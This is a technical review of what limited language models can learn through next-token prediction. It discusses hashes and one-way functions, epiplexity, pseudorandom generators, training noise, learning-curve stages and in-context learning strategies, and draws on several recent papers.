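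Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A journalist can look up what happened on a given day, but a predictor has to predict it without looking it up. People may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict using a fixed number of layers per token. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than whatever generated the text.

Suppose a website lists pairs of a hash and its plaintext, and each plaintext has 100 bits of entropy, about as much as eight words drawn at random from a list of 5,800. The plaintext determines the hash, so the pair also has 100 bits of entropy, whichever part comes first. If the hash comes first, the prediction optimum assigns a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ hashes that can occur, so the loss on the hash is 100 bits. Only one plaintext fits the hash, so the loss on the plaintext is zero.

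A predictor limited to feasible computation cannot compute which hashes can occur, so it gives all 2²⁵⁶ 256-bit strings the same probability, and its loss on the hash is 256 bits. It cannot invert the hash either, since trying every plaintext at a rate of a trillion per second would take about 40 billion years. Its loss on the plaintext is therefore another 100 bits, which brings the total to 356. Of the 256 bits above the optimum, 156 come from treating the hash as completely random and 100 from failing to invert it.

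| Order | Predictor | Hash (bits) | Plaintext (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash first | Prediction optimum | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hash first | Feasible predictor | 256 | 100 | 356 |
| Plaintext first | Can compute the hash | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Plaintext first | Cannot compute the hash | 256 | 100 | 356 |

When the plaintext comes first, the loss depends on whether the model can compute the hash from it. SHA-256 takes 64 rounds, each of which needs the result of the previous one, and the model has to finish them all before it predicts the first digit. A model that carried out 40 rounds correctly would still get a random-looking result and a loss of 4 bits per digit, so the loss would not guide training towards the full calculation. An ordinary language model therefore probably has a total loss of about 356 bits in either order.

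### A one-way function small enough to test

Finzi and colleagues ran experiments with a simpler function that researchers believe to be one-way. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and updates them all at once according to a fixed rule. Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and both the cell and its right neighbour are 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0.

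When a transformer read the starting row first and predicted the row eight steps later, its loss reached the true entropy. When it read the later row first and predicted the starting row, its loss stayed above the true entropy. Both orders contain the same information, so the gap reflects how hard the computation is.

The forward direction also becomes too hard if the calculation is long enough. In another experiment, with 48 steps on a row of 64 cells, training made no progress on rule 30, although the two rule 30 experiments differed in more than the number of steps. The longer calculation is loosely comparable to computing SHA-256 within one prediction.

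Finzi and colleagues also tested prediction with only a little information missing. They applied rule 30 four times to 32 cells, hid the first h cells of the starting row and trained a model to predict the result. The loss fell to h bits, which is the entropy of the hidden cells, but the computation needed to reach this grew exponentially with h. This would fit a model that tries all 2ʰ possible values and discards those that do not match the output so far. A hash is therefore a serious obstacle only if the plaintext has a lot of entropy. A model could even memorise the hashes of all 10,000 four-digit PINs, which takes about 2.6 million bits.

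### Why training does not produce a correct hasher

Yudkowsky contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Such a generator could pass even a test that checks hashes by choosing a plaintext, hashing it, and printing the hash followed by the plaintext.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked whether a language model might do the same when it writes text. Before writing, the model could draw several plaintexts and compute their hashes. It could then write one of the hashes, followed by the matching plaintext. If it drew the plaintexts with the right frequencies, its pairs would have exactly the right distribution. But the commenter argued that next-token training would remove this strategy, even from a model with its own source of randomness, and that the trained model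 would write a random-looking hash and then an unrelated plaintext.

The reason is that training measures the model's predictions on real hashes instead of the hashes it might write. Suppose the model has drawn one plaintext and gives half its probability to the first digit of that plaintext's hash, with the other half spread evenly over the other 15 digits. The real digit agrees with it once in 16 cases, so the average loss is

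(1/16) · log₂ 2 + (15/16) · log₂ 30 ≈ 4.66 bits

A uniform guess has a loss of 4 bits per hexadecimal digit. If the model instead samples a possible plaintext and favors the digits of its hash, the first mismatch shows that the plaintext is wrong, and the model can go back to uniform guessing. This strategy therefore adds only about 0.7 bits of loss per hash, but it gains practically nothing, because the chance of having sampled the right plaintext is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To avoid the added loss, the model would have to average over all possible plaintexts, which is infeasible.

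The best achievable predictor for this list therefore writes pairs that are almost always wrong. A much simpler program could write correct pairs, but it could not calculate the probability of each next digit.

Another commenter objected that a model could still benefit from hashing if it had some chance of predicting the plaintext. The commenter argued that raising the probability of a correct hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ would in principle be an improvement, and that the model might carry over a method from easier cases. The reply was that Yudkowsky's argument assumes a plaintext with high entropy, and that training favors guessing at the base rate when success is so rare. A model strong enough to break SHA-256 would confirm Yudkowsky's point, and a harder function would pose the same problem again.

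How much a model can save by computing hashes depends on how predictable the plaintext is. If the context narrows the plaintext to 1,000 equally likely candidates, a model that can hash them all needs about 10 bits to encode the hash instead of 256. If the plaintext has 100 bits of entropy, even a million candidates would include the right one with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁴, so the average saving is negligible.

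In a longer critique, a commenter in the thread argued that the difficulty of a task implies little about a system that attempts it. The commenter pointed out that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but this reveals little about how their minds work. People and language models both have limited computation, so what matters is how they divide it among predictions. A model would use little of it on a list of random numbers.

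Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to solve the model's task, and that this refutes the idea that imitation caps a model at human ability. His critic agreed that no such cap exists but still rejected the comparison of difficulty. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that a person could not remember, but that does not make the phone more intelligent overall.

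The critique describes limited models better than Yudkowsky's examples do. Those examples show that perfect prediction would take far more ability than the people who wrote the text have, but they don't show which parts of that ability a limited model acquires. It acquires none of the ability to predict hashes, and guesses uniformly instead. It is less clear how much it acquires for news reports and scientific results, because better inference can improve some predictions about them.

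### A general limit on next-token prediction

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved a more general result about autoregressive models, which build up the probability of a text one token at a time. They consider a language in which each line contains a logical formula and an assignment of values that makes it true. One such formula is

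(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

and 1101, which makes every variable except A₃ true, satisfies it. Checking a line is easy, because it only requires filling in the values. Finding out whether a formula has any solution is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast on all formulas.

Predicting the next symbol in this language would solve that problem. For any formula F, we can write the larger formula "not B, or F", where B is a new variable that receives its value first. The larger formula is always true when B is 0, but when B is 1 it can be true only if F has a solution. The probability that the first value is 1 is therefore above zero exactly when F is satisfiable. A model that could quickly calculate this probability could also quickly decide whether any formula is satisfiable.

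The proof allows unlimited data and computation for training, and even parameters supplied by an all-knowing source, as long as the number of parameters and the time per prediction grow no faster than polynomially with the length of the text. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such model can give positive probability to exactly the valid lines. For a similar language, no such model can approximate all the positive next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor.

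Other designs avoid the limit but make it harder either to sample text or to calculate its probability. An energy-based model scores whole texts without calculating next-token probabilities, which makes it hard to sample from. A latent-variable model first draws a hidden string and then generates text that depends on it, much as the hasher first draws a plaintext. It can generate valid lines, but calculating the probability of a given line requires summing over every hidden string that could have led to it. Lin and colleagues show that the hidden string adds power only if it comes before the visible text.

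These results concern the worst cases in an artificial language, as texts become arbitrarily long. It is an open question whether most languages with easily checked lines have the same property. Lin and colleagues also multiplied an ordinary model's probabilities by a learned score for the whole text, which slightly improved predictions on three sets of natural text. But the scoring network added parameters, so the gain may not come from overcoming the limit.

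### What training does with a random digit

Suppose a model is trained to predict hashes one hexadecimal digit at a time. (Real tokenisers often combine several digits into a token, which changes the numbers but not the argument.) The model soon learns to give each of the 16 possible digits a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits per digit.

At this point, the model's probability for each digit matches how often that digit comes next, so the expected gradient is zero and only noise from individual examples remains.

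To predict the next digit better than chance, the model would have to compute some feature of the context that is correlated with that digit. Such a feature would also distinguish the string from a random one. Pseudorandom strings have no such feature, so further training cannot improve the predictions. Storing information about new hashes would also use capacity without improving any later prediction.

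The irreducible term in a fitted scaling law can be higher than the true entropy floor, even if the formula and the fit are otherwise right. Small models and the largest feasible ones have about the same loss on new hashes, so a curve fitted to real models counts all of that loss as irreducible, including the part that the prediction optimum would avoid. New hashes make up little of ordinary text, but any other inference that no feasible model can make would have the same effect.

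### Random strings that come back

The SHA-256 hash of an empty file begins with e3b0c442 and appears on many web pages. If it occurs often enough, a model can memorise it like any other fact, using up to 256 bits.

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) tracked this process in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* by training models on the same random string up to 100 times. Most of the strings were made of letters from an alphabet of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters. The models came from the Pythia, Phi and Llama-2 families and had 70 million to 13 billion parameters.

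Learning usually went through two phases. In the guessing phase, the models moved their probability onto the letters that occurred in the string, but did not yet predict which letter came where. Their accuracy levelled off at the level of random guessing, and the entropy of their predictions rose to its maximum. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, this phase took about eight passes over a string of 1,024 letters. In the memorisation phase, the entropy fell towards zero and accuracy rose towards 100%. The models learned the letters in no particular order.

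The Llama-2 models could skip the guessing phase for Latin letters because they inferred the alphabet from about 100 tokens of context. With other alphabets, Llama-2 13B also went through the guessing phase. A uniform guess over the right symbols can therefore come either from training on a particular string or from a general ability to recognise random text.

Strings from larger alphabets contain more bits, yet the models memorised them faster. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B did not finish memorising strings drawn from two or four letters within 100 passes. Lower-entropy strings also took longer to memorise when Speicher and colleagues kept the alphabet at 26 letters and lowered the entropy by making "a" more common, so entropy matters more than alphabet size. One possible reason is that short sequences repeat more often in low-entropy strings. Three consecutive letters nearly always identify a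 single place in a 1,024-letter string drawn from 26 letters, but recur over a hundred times in one drawn from two. The number of bits in a string therefore does not reliably predict how fast a model memorises it, even if it limits how much the model can store.

Models also forgot strings they had memorised when they trained on new ones, but they forgot less and learned faster as they trained on more strings.

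### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Ordinary information theory has no place for the difference between a hash and a simple pattern, because it assumes unlimited computation. The entropy of a pseudorandom string is only the entropy of its seed, however long the string is. Finzi and colleagues therefore define two quantities that depend on the computation available. For a data set X, consider every program P that can calculate probabilities and draw samples within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

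length of P in bits + expected value of log₂ [1/P(X)]

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. At the minimum, this term is the time-bounded entropy H_T, which measures how much of the data remains unpredictable. The program's length is the epiplexity S_T, which measures how much structure an observer with this much computation can extract.

A string of random bits has a high H_T and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives all strings equal probability is the best available. A string of alternating zeros and ones is low in both. For a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that, with polynomial time,

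n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage that a feasible test has over guessing. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, the ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits, but the time-bounded entropy is close to a million. The epiplexity stays near a constant, so a pseudorandom string offers a feasible learner almost nothing to learn.

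They also prove that the order of the data affects its total time-bounded entropy. If a one-way function is a permutation of the n-bit strings, the entropy is higher when the function's output comes before its input. As n grows, the guaranteed gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. This guarantee is much weaker than the 256-bit gap in the hash example, which assumes that no feasible method beats a uniform guess.

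Researchers cannot search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe the trained network. Their simpler estimate is the area under the loss curve above its final value. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time. They call this estimate heuristic, and it is usually several times higher than their more rigorous one. The two generally rank data in the same order of structure.

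Three rules for rows of cells, each applied 48 times, illustrate the possibilities:

| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Soon reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| Rule 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| Rule 54 | Falls slowly | Medium | High |

Most of the difficult inferences in natural text are probably more like rule 54 than rule 30. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, while a model has to infer the murderer's name from the clues. Inferring the name is harder than writing down one already chosen, but a model can gradually get better at it.

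Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games in which either the moves or the final position came first. Inferring the moves from the final position is harder than working out the final position from the moves. With enough computation, the harder order gave both a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on two other tasks, models from both orders were about equally good at chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were much better at judging which side had the advantage. Inferring the moves had apparently taught them more about positions.

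Putting a hash before its plaintext would not have this benefit, because a model can't learn to invert the hash. A higher loss can therefore accompany either more learning or none. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, since the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

### Generators that only look random

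Many generators in everyday software pass statistical tests for randomness without being pseudorandom in the cryptographic sense. A linear congruential generator produces each number from the last by

xₜ₊₁ = (a · xₜ + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a start at 0, the sequence begins 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. It looks irregular, but each number has the same last two binary digits as the number four places earlier.

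Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that transformers discover this kind of regularity. If m is a power of two and the generator runs through all m numbers before repeating, the k lowest binary digits repeat every 2ᵏ steps. The models learned to copy these digits from 2ᵏ places back, using the largest k that the context allowed. To predict the higher digits, they also used numbers at intermediate distances. Their accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as the context became long enough to look back twice as far.

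A transformer with one layer and one attention head (the component that looks up earlier tokens) was enough to learn the sequences with modulus m = 2,048. Larger models learned to predict sequences with moduli up to 2³², including sequences whose values of a and c had not occurred in training. The number of examples a model needed in its context grew roughly as the fourth root of m, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many.

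Predicting sequences with an unfamiliar modulus was harder and required at least three layers. The models estimated the modulus from the largest number in the context and then chose a suitable way to represent the numbers. This worked for moduli up to 2¹⁶. In both settings, the models first learned to copy sequences that repeated within the context and only later found the rule for longer ones. A long stretch without progress therefore does not prove that a token is unlearnable.

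*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy in predicting the output of the Mersenne Twister, another widely used non-cryptographic generator, with its numbers reduced to 8, 12 or 16 bits. Both results show that human readers and standard statistical tests are unreliable guides to what a model can predict, but neither suggests that transformers can predict SHA-256.

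### Noise in the training text

Even if a model can learn nothing from random tokens, they might still harm it by interfering with what it learns from real text. Ru, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) by training GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the data was random tokens. They drew these tokens almost uniformly from a vocabulary of about 50,000, with about 100 tokens appearing more often than the rest.

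The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. Part of this increase arose because the models trained with noise had seen less clean text after the same number of training steps. The loss on the noise fell very slowly. A uniform guess over the vocabulary has a loss of 10.8 nats, so with 20% noise the random tokens could add as much as 2.2 nats to the average training loss per token while hardly changing the predictions on real text.

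Garbled text probably does little damage because a model can recognise it from its context. Ru and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that noise and clean text never share a context, so a model can guess uniformly on noise without changing its predictions for clean text. This fits Howe and Wingate's finding that a model learned English as efficiently alongside random tokens as without them. Noise that is hard to recognise, such as a wrong date in an otherwise normal article, could do more damage.

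Ru and colleagues warn that noise may reduce accuracy on later tasks even when the loss hardly changes, but their results give little support to this for nearly uniform noise. On four text classification tests, the average accuracy of the noisy models was between 0.1 points lower and 0.5 points higher than that of the clean model. The clearest drop came from noise drawn from a bell-shaped distribution over token IDs, which lowered the average from 71.2% to 69.8% with one type of classifier but not with the other.

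Random tokens still use up computation, which is a reason to skip them. *Rho-1* (2024) introduced selective language modelling, which trains a model only on tokens that suit its current stage of learning, and reported benefits in mathematics and in general use. Loss alone is a poor basis for choosing tokens, because it can be high either when the model still has something to learn or when there is nothing to learn. Training on the tokens with the highest loss would favour hashes, while discarding those tokens, as in Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation, also removes difficult but informative text. A better test is whether the loss falls with further training or in a stronger model, because the loss on new hash digits stays at 4 bits.

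## Which simpler predictors stand in for the full one

A model that cannot invert a hash gives every possible digit the same probability. This uniform guess is a much simpler predictor than the one it replaces. On ordinary text, a limited model does far better than a uniform guess, but it still computes something other than the true distribution. It could average the true distributions of contexts that it cannot tell apart, or it could run a different algorithm whose predictions happen to be close to the true distribution on common text. Researchers have found both, sometimes in the same model at different points in training.

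### From word frequencies to longer contexts

Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter model on 5.1 billion tokens of English web text, going through the text about six times. The copies differed only in their random seed and the order of the text. The researchers saved each copy at 222 points during training and had the saved versions complete passages that were not in the training text.

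| Training step | Tokens processed | Typical completions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Random tokens |
| 100 | 3.3 million | 99.8% of tokens are "the", a comma or a full stop |
| 1,000 | 33 million | Stock phrases; 86.5% of completions contain "of the first" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | Coherent sentences; 10.8% of completions keep repeating a phrase |
| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | Text that fits the context better; 6.0% keep repeating a phrase |
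| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | Several coherent sentences in a row; 4.7% keep repeating a phrase |

The early completions look cruder than the predictions behind them because Chang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3. At that temperature, a word half as probable as another is sampled only about a tenth as often, so slightly less likely words rarely appear in the output.

They therefore also compared the networks' probabilities with those of n-gram models, which use counts to predict each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. A unigram model ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. The networks resembled a unigram model most closely at around step 1,000, and their resemblance to the 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

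An ideal n-gram model is a blurred version of the prediction optimum in an exact sense. Let s be the last n − 1 tokens and let c run over all the longer contexts that end in s. Then

p(y | s) = Σ P(c | s) · p(y | c)

When a model has to make one prediction for several contexts, it minimises cross-entropy by predicting the arithmetic average of their next-token distributions, weighted by how often each context occurs. Early in training, the model seems to move from one such average to the next, distinguishing more contexts each time.

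The network cannot be storing a table of n-gram counts. A corpus of this size can contain billions of different five-token sequences, while the network's 124 million parameters hold perhaps 250 million bits at 2 bits each. Its predictions also correlate only loosely with those of each n-gram model. The network reaches similar predictions by some more compact method, so even at this stage n-gram models describe its output better than its workings.

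Frequent tokens reached a lower final loss, and the models learned them earlier, forgot them less often and predicted them more consistently across the five copies. Context mattered less, with short and common contexts giving only slightly earlier and more stable predictions. Chang and colleagues count a token as learned once its loss is halfway between chance and the lowest value it reaches, which is an easy threshold to meet. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, chance is 15.6 bits. If the loss on a token eventually falls to 4 bits, the token counts as learned at 9.8 bits, when the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 900.

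The loss on a single token often jumps up or down even while the average over the corpus falls smoothly, and the jumps were surprisingly consistent between copies. The n-gram stages may explain some of these jumps. A comma is common overall but rare after "of", so when one does follow "of", a unigram model gives it a fairly high probability and a 2-gram model gives it a very low one. The loss on that comma therefore rises when the network starts to use the previous word. It may fall again once the network can use enough context to predict the comma.

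### How far back the data let a model look

The theory that Cagnetta and colleagues developed turns this growth in usable context into a scaling law. They call the distance beyond which links between tokens disappear in the sampling noise the prediction time horizon, n*. If the strongest link between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^(−β), setting it equal to the noise in a corpus of P tokens gives

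n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

With n tokens of context, the next-token entropy is above its limit by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). A model that makes full use of the context within its horizon and none beyond it therefore has an excess loss of

L(P) − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

where H∞ is the entropy with unlimited context. Both exponents come from the text, so the theory has nothing to fit to the learning curve it predicts.

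Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.265 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Halving the excess loss therefore requires a horizon about 8 times longer for the stories and 14 times longer for Wikipedia. Each additional token of distant context reduces the average loss only slightly, so a predictor with a short memory can come close to the optimum.

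A second test of the theory measured the loss separately for each context length n. Longer contexts need more training data before they become useful, so the loss curves start to fall at different points. Dividing each loss by n^(−γ) and each amount of data by n^(2β) made the curves approximately overlap, which would be unexpected if the horizon did not govern learning.

The theory assumes that a model learns to use the context within its horizon faster than the horizon grows. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models, because the number of possible contexts grows very rapidly with their length and a table of counts has to learn each one separately. Deep networks can apparently apply what they learn in one context to many others. The theory also applies only when performance is limited by the amount of data. The experiments used models large enough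 that their size didn't matter, and a model that is too small for its data won't necessarily lose distant context first.

### Copies that improve while growing apart

If every limited model learned the same approximation to the optimal predictor, copies trained from different random seeds would make the same predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far this holds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They took five copies each of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and calculated the average KL divergence between the next-token distributions of pairs of copies.

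At first all copies give nearly uniform predictions, so they hardly differ. Between steps 16 and 256 they become even more similar because they all approach the unigram distribution. They diverge sharply from step 256 to about step 2,000, then slowly become more similar again. The loss falls throughout, so while the copies diverge from each other, they still get closer to the true distribution. At the unigram stage they all make the same large error of ignoring context, and once they start to use context, each copy makes its own mistakes.

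The larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones mostly did not reconverge, and finished training about as far apart as they had started. Copies agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent tokens, they ended up further apart than they had been before training.

Chang and colleagues found closer agreement between copies. After step 1,000, the losses of any two copies had a correlation above 0.95, which dipped around the 5-gram stage and then rose steadily. The two results differ partly because the studies used different measures. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two unigram models that differ only in temperature would have almost perfectly correlated losses, even if one were far more confident than the other. KL divergence captures that difference. However, Fehlauer and colleagues used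 a small sample of 4,662 tokens of English text, and the learning rate was still rising during the first phases, which may have affected the pattern.

For small models, a single best reachable predictor is an idealisation. Training produces roughly the same stand-in every time for common words, but the stand-in for rare words depends on the random seed. This is consistent with the improvement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues got by averaging copies of one model.

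The last phase begins around the time models get markedly better at using long contexts. Earlier research linked that improvement to induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training. Their evidence is only that the two changes coincide, but all copies of the model would plausibly learn a copying rule, because it works in any text that repeats itself.

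### Grammar first, then facts by frequency

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, explain the order of learning by treating a language model as a method of compressing text. As in the definition of epiplexity, the full description of a corpus consists of the model and the code that reconstructs the corpus with its help. For a corpus X, the shortest possible code with a model of at most k bits is

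h(k) = min { −log₂ P(X) : the description of P takes at most k bits }

How well the best predictor of each size can do is given by a version of the Kolmogorov structure function. As in the knapsack problem, the best use of limited space is to store the patterns that improve prediction most per bit. Grammar therefore comes before facts, because it is useful in every sentence. Beyond a certain size, only noise is left to store.

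Nobody can compute this function for real text, so Pan and colleagues analysed an artificial source instead. To produce a sentence, the source draws a fact and then a random way of wording it. The wording follows a grammar with a fixed number of parameters. The facts come from a process that mostly returns to facts it has used before, in proportion to how often it has used them, but never stops introducing new ones. After N sentences, an ideal learner's excess loss is at most about

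C₁/N^(1−a) + C₂/N

where the first term comes from facts, the second from grammar, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly new facts appear. If a is 0.5, a hundred times more text reduces the grammar term by a factor of 100 and the fact term by a factor of 10.

Grammar comes first in Pan and colleagues' result largely because their source gives it a fixed number of parameters, and a model will learn any such component faster than one that keeps growing. Real grammar has rare constructions, and Fehlauer and colleagues cite research in which models learned sentences with more complex structures more slowly. How often a pattern occurs may therefore matter more than whether it is grammatical or factual. The seed experiments fit either explanation, since function words are both grammatical and frequent.

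The second half of the account has firmer support. Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on text about invented people whose frequencies followed a power law, and split the facts into four classes by frequency. As model size increased, loss fell and levelled off first for the most common class, then for the others in order of frequency. Each model had its own threshold frequency, as in the experiments with invented biographies in web text. By this account, a limited model reproduces common facts accurately and lacks rare ones, whereas "blurred" suggests that it would be slightly wrong about all of them.

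### Averages that hide opposite movements

Two models can have the same average loss even if one is slightly worse on every token and the other is better on most tokens but much worse on a few. *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean loss per token with the median and the 95th percentile, which only 5% of tokens exceed.

They first trained a 34-million-parameter model on TinyStories in the ordinary way, then used it as the teacher for students of the same size. One student learned from the teacher's full distribution. The others learned only from the teacher's 40, 15 or 5 most probable tokens in each context, with the probabilities scaled up to add to one. Claude Sonnet 4 graded 200 story continuations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

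| Model | Mean loss (nats) | Median loss | 95th percentile | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student has the worst mean loss and the best median loss. Suppose the teacher's five most probable tokens hold 90% of its probability in some context. Scaling their probabilities up to sum to 1 lowers the student's loss on each by −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Nothing in the student's training keeps the probability of the other tokens from falling, yet one of them still comes next about 10% of the time if the teacher is right. In the experiment, the top-5 student's loss exceeded 10 nats on 2.9% of tokens, compared with 0.4% for the teacher.

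This student approximates a truncated version of the teacher, and the teacher itself approximates the true distribution imperfectly. Training still minimises forward KL, but the target no longer includes the teacher's rare continuations. The grades were unsurprisingly no lower, since a reader of one story cannot notice the continuations that a model never writes. Sampling also excluded every token outside each model's own top 40. The top-5 student's advantage over the full-distribution student was statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher was within the margin of error.

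Guo and colleagues compared 18 saved versions of models trained in the ordinary way, which differed in size, learning rate and training time. Mean and median loss gave the same ranking in 96% of pairs, compared with only 51% among the teacher and its students. The mean loss is therefore a fair summary when models differ only in how far plain next-token training has gone, at least for small models and simple stories, but it becomes unreliable when the objective changes.

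Further training on a narrow set of examples can have the same effect. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 120 invented facts and tested it on new wordings of the questions. Between the 4th and 12th passes over the examples, the mean loss on the right answers rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346 nats. Accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%, and the median loss, already close to zero, fell further. The mean rose because the model now assigned very low probabilities to a small number of the right answers.

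### Memorised tasks or a general rule

To find out which algorithm a network has learned, researchers need problems where they can write down the candidates. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer saw example inputs x, each with an output y = w · x plus random noise, and had to predict the output for the next input. Its loss was the squared error, which corresponds to cross-entropy when the noise is Gaussian. The researchers drew M lists at random from a Gaussian distribution and used only these as training tasks.

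The optimal predictor for this training set knows all M lists. It weights each one by how well it fits the examples so far and averages them:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ · exp(−Eᵢ/(2σ²)) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/(2σ²))

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of list i on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A simpler predictor ignores the set and treats every possible list as a candidate, with the Gaussian distribution as its prior. This is ridge regression:

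ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X and y collect the examples. It needs no stored lists, but it has a higher loss on the training tasks.

With few tasks in the training set, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and failed on new tasks. Once the number of tasks passed a threshold, on the order of 10,000, it behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks about as well as the training ones. Ridge regression does worse than the optimal predictor on the training distribution and better outside it. It also assigns probability to lists far from all M training lists, so it is not just a less precise version of the optimal predictor. The two still give similar predictions on the training tasks when M is large, because thousands of random lists fill the space rather densely.

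*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trade-off between loss and complexity as the explanation. Besides regression, the paper studies a simpler problem in which the model predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. A memorising predictor infers which of the training urns the balls came from, while a generalising predictor allows for every possible mixture of colours.

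Suppose the training set contains only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the first 100 draws give 60 red and 40 black balls. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn, so it gives red a probability of 90%. If all mixtures are equally likely in advance, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of (60 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 60%. When the balls come from one of the two training urns, the predictors soon agree closely.

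Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the trained network as a weighted average of the two predictors. In outline, the weights after N training steps follow

log (weight of memorising / weight of generalising) = g(N) · (L_gen − L_mem) − K

where L_gen and L_mem are the predictors' losses on the training tasks, g(N) grows with training, and K is a penalty for the extra complexity of memorising. The lower loss of the memorising predictor counts for more as training goes on, while the penalty stays the same. A network can therefore generalise at first and memorise later. More tasks raise K and also shrink the difference in loss, so the switch comes later, and the delay grows more than in proportion to the number of tasks. This account predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly, without using their weights.

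If this result carries over to language, a model sometimes uses the simpler algorithm only until it has enough training and capacity to benefit from the complicated one. But there are many more than two candidate algorithms for predicting natural text, and nobody can list them.

### Belief updating through an attention layer

Even a network that has found the right general method may be unable to carry it out exactly. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained small transformers on hidden Markov models. Such a source moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each step. The optimal predictor keeps a belief, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it with every token:

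new belief ∝ old belief × T⁽ˣ⁾

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. How much a token should change the belief depends on the belief so far, so the updates have to happen in order.

A single attention layer processes all earlier tokens at once and adds up a contribution from each, so it cannot work through them in order. Piotrowski and colleagues changed the equations for optimal prediction to fit this limit. In their version, each token shifts the belief by an amount that shrinks with distance and does not depend on the other tokens.

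Adding a fixed shift for each token can produce an impossible probability. For example, suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. It stays in the same state with a probability of 90%, and the token it emits matches the state 80% of the time. The first token "a" raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%, and a second "a" should raise it to 92%. Each token's influence fades by a factor of 0.8 per step, so adding two fixed shifts of 30 points gives 50 + 30 + 24 = 104%. The second "a" should add less than the first because A is already likely, but a plain sum cannot account for that. A network with one attention layer can make the shifts smaller or correct the total afterwards, but it cannot follow the exact procedure.

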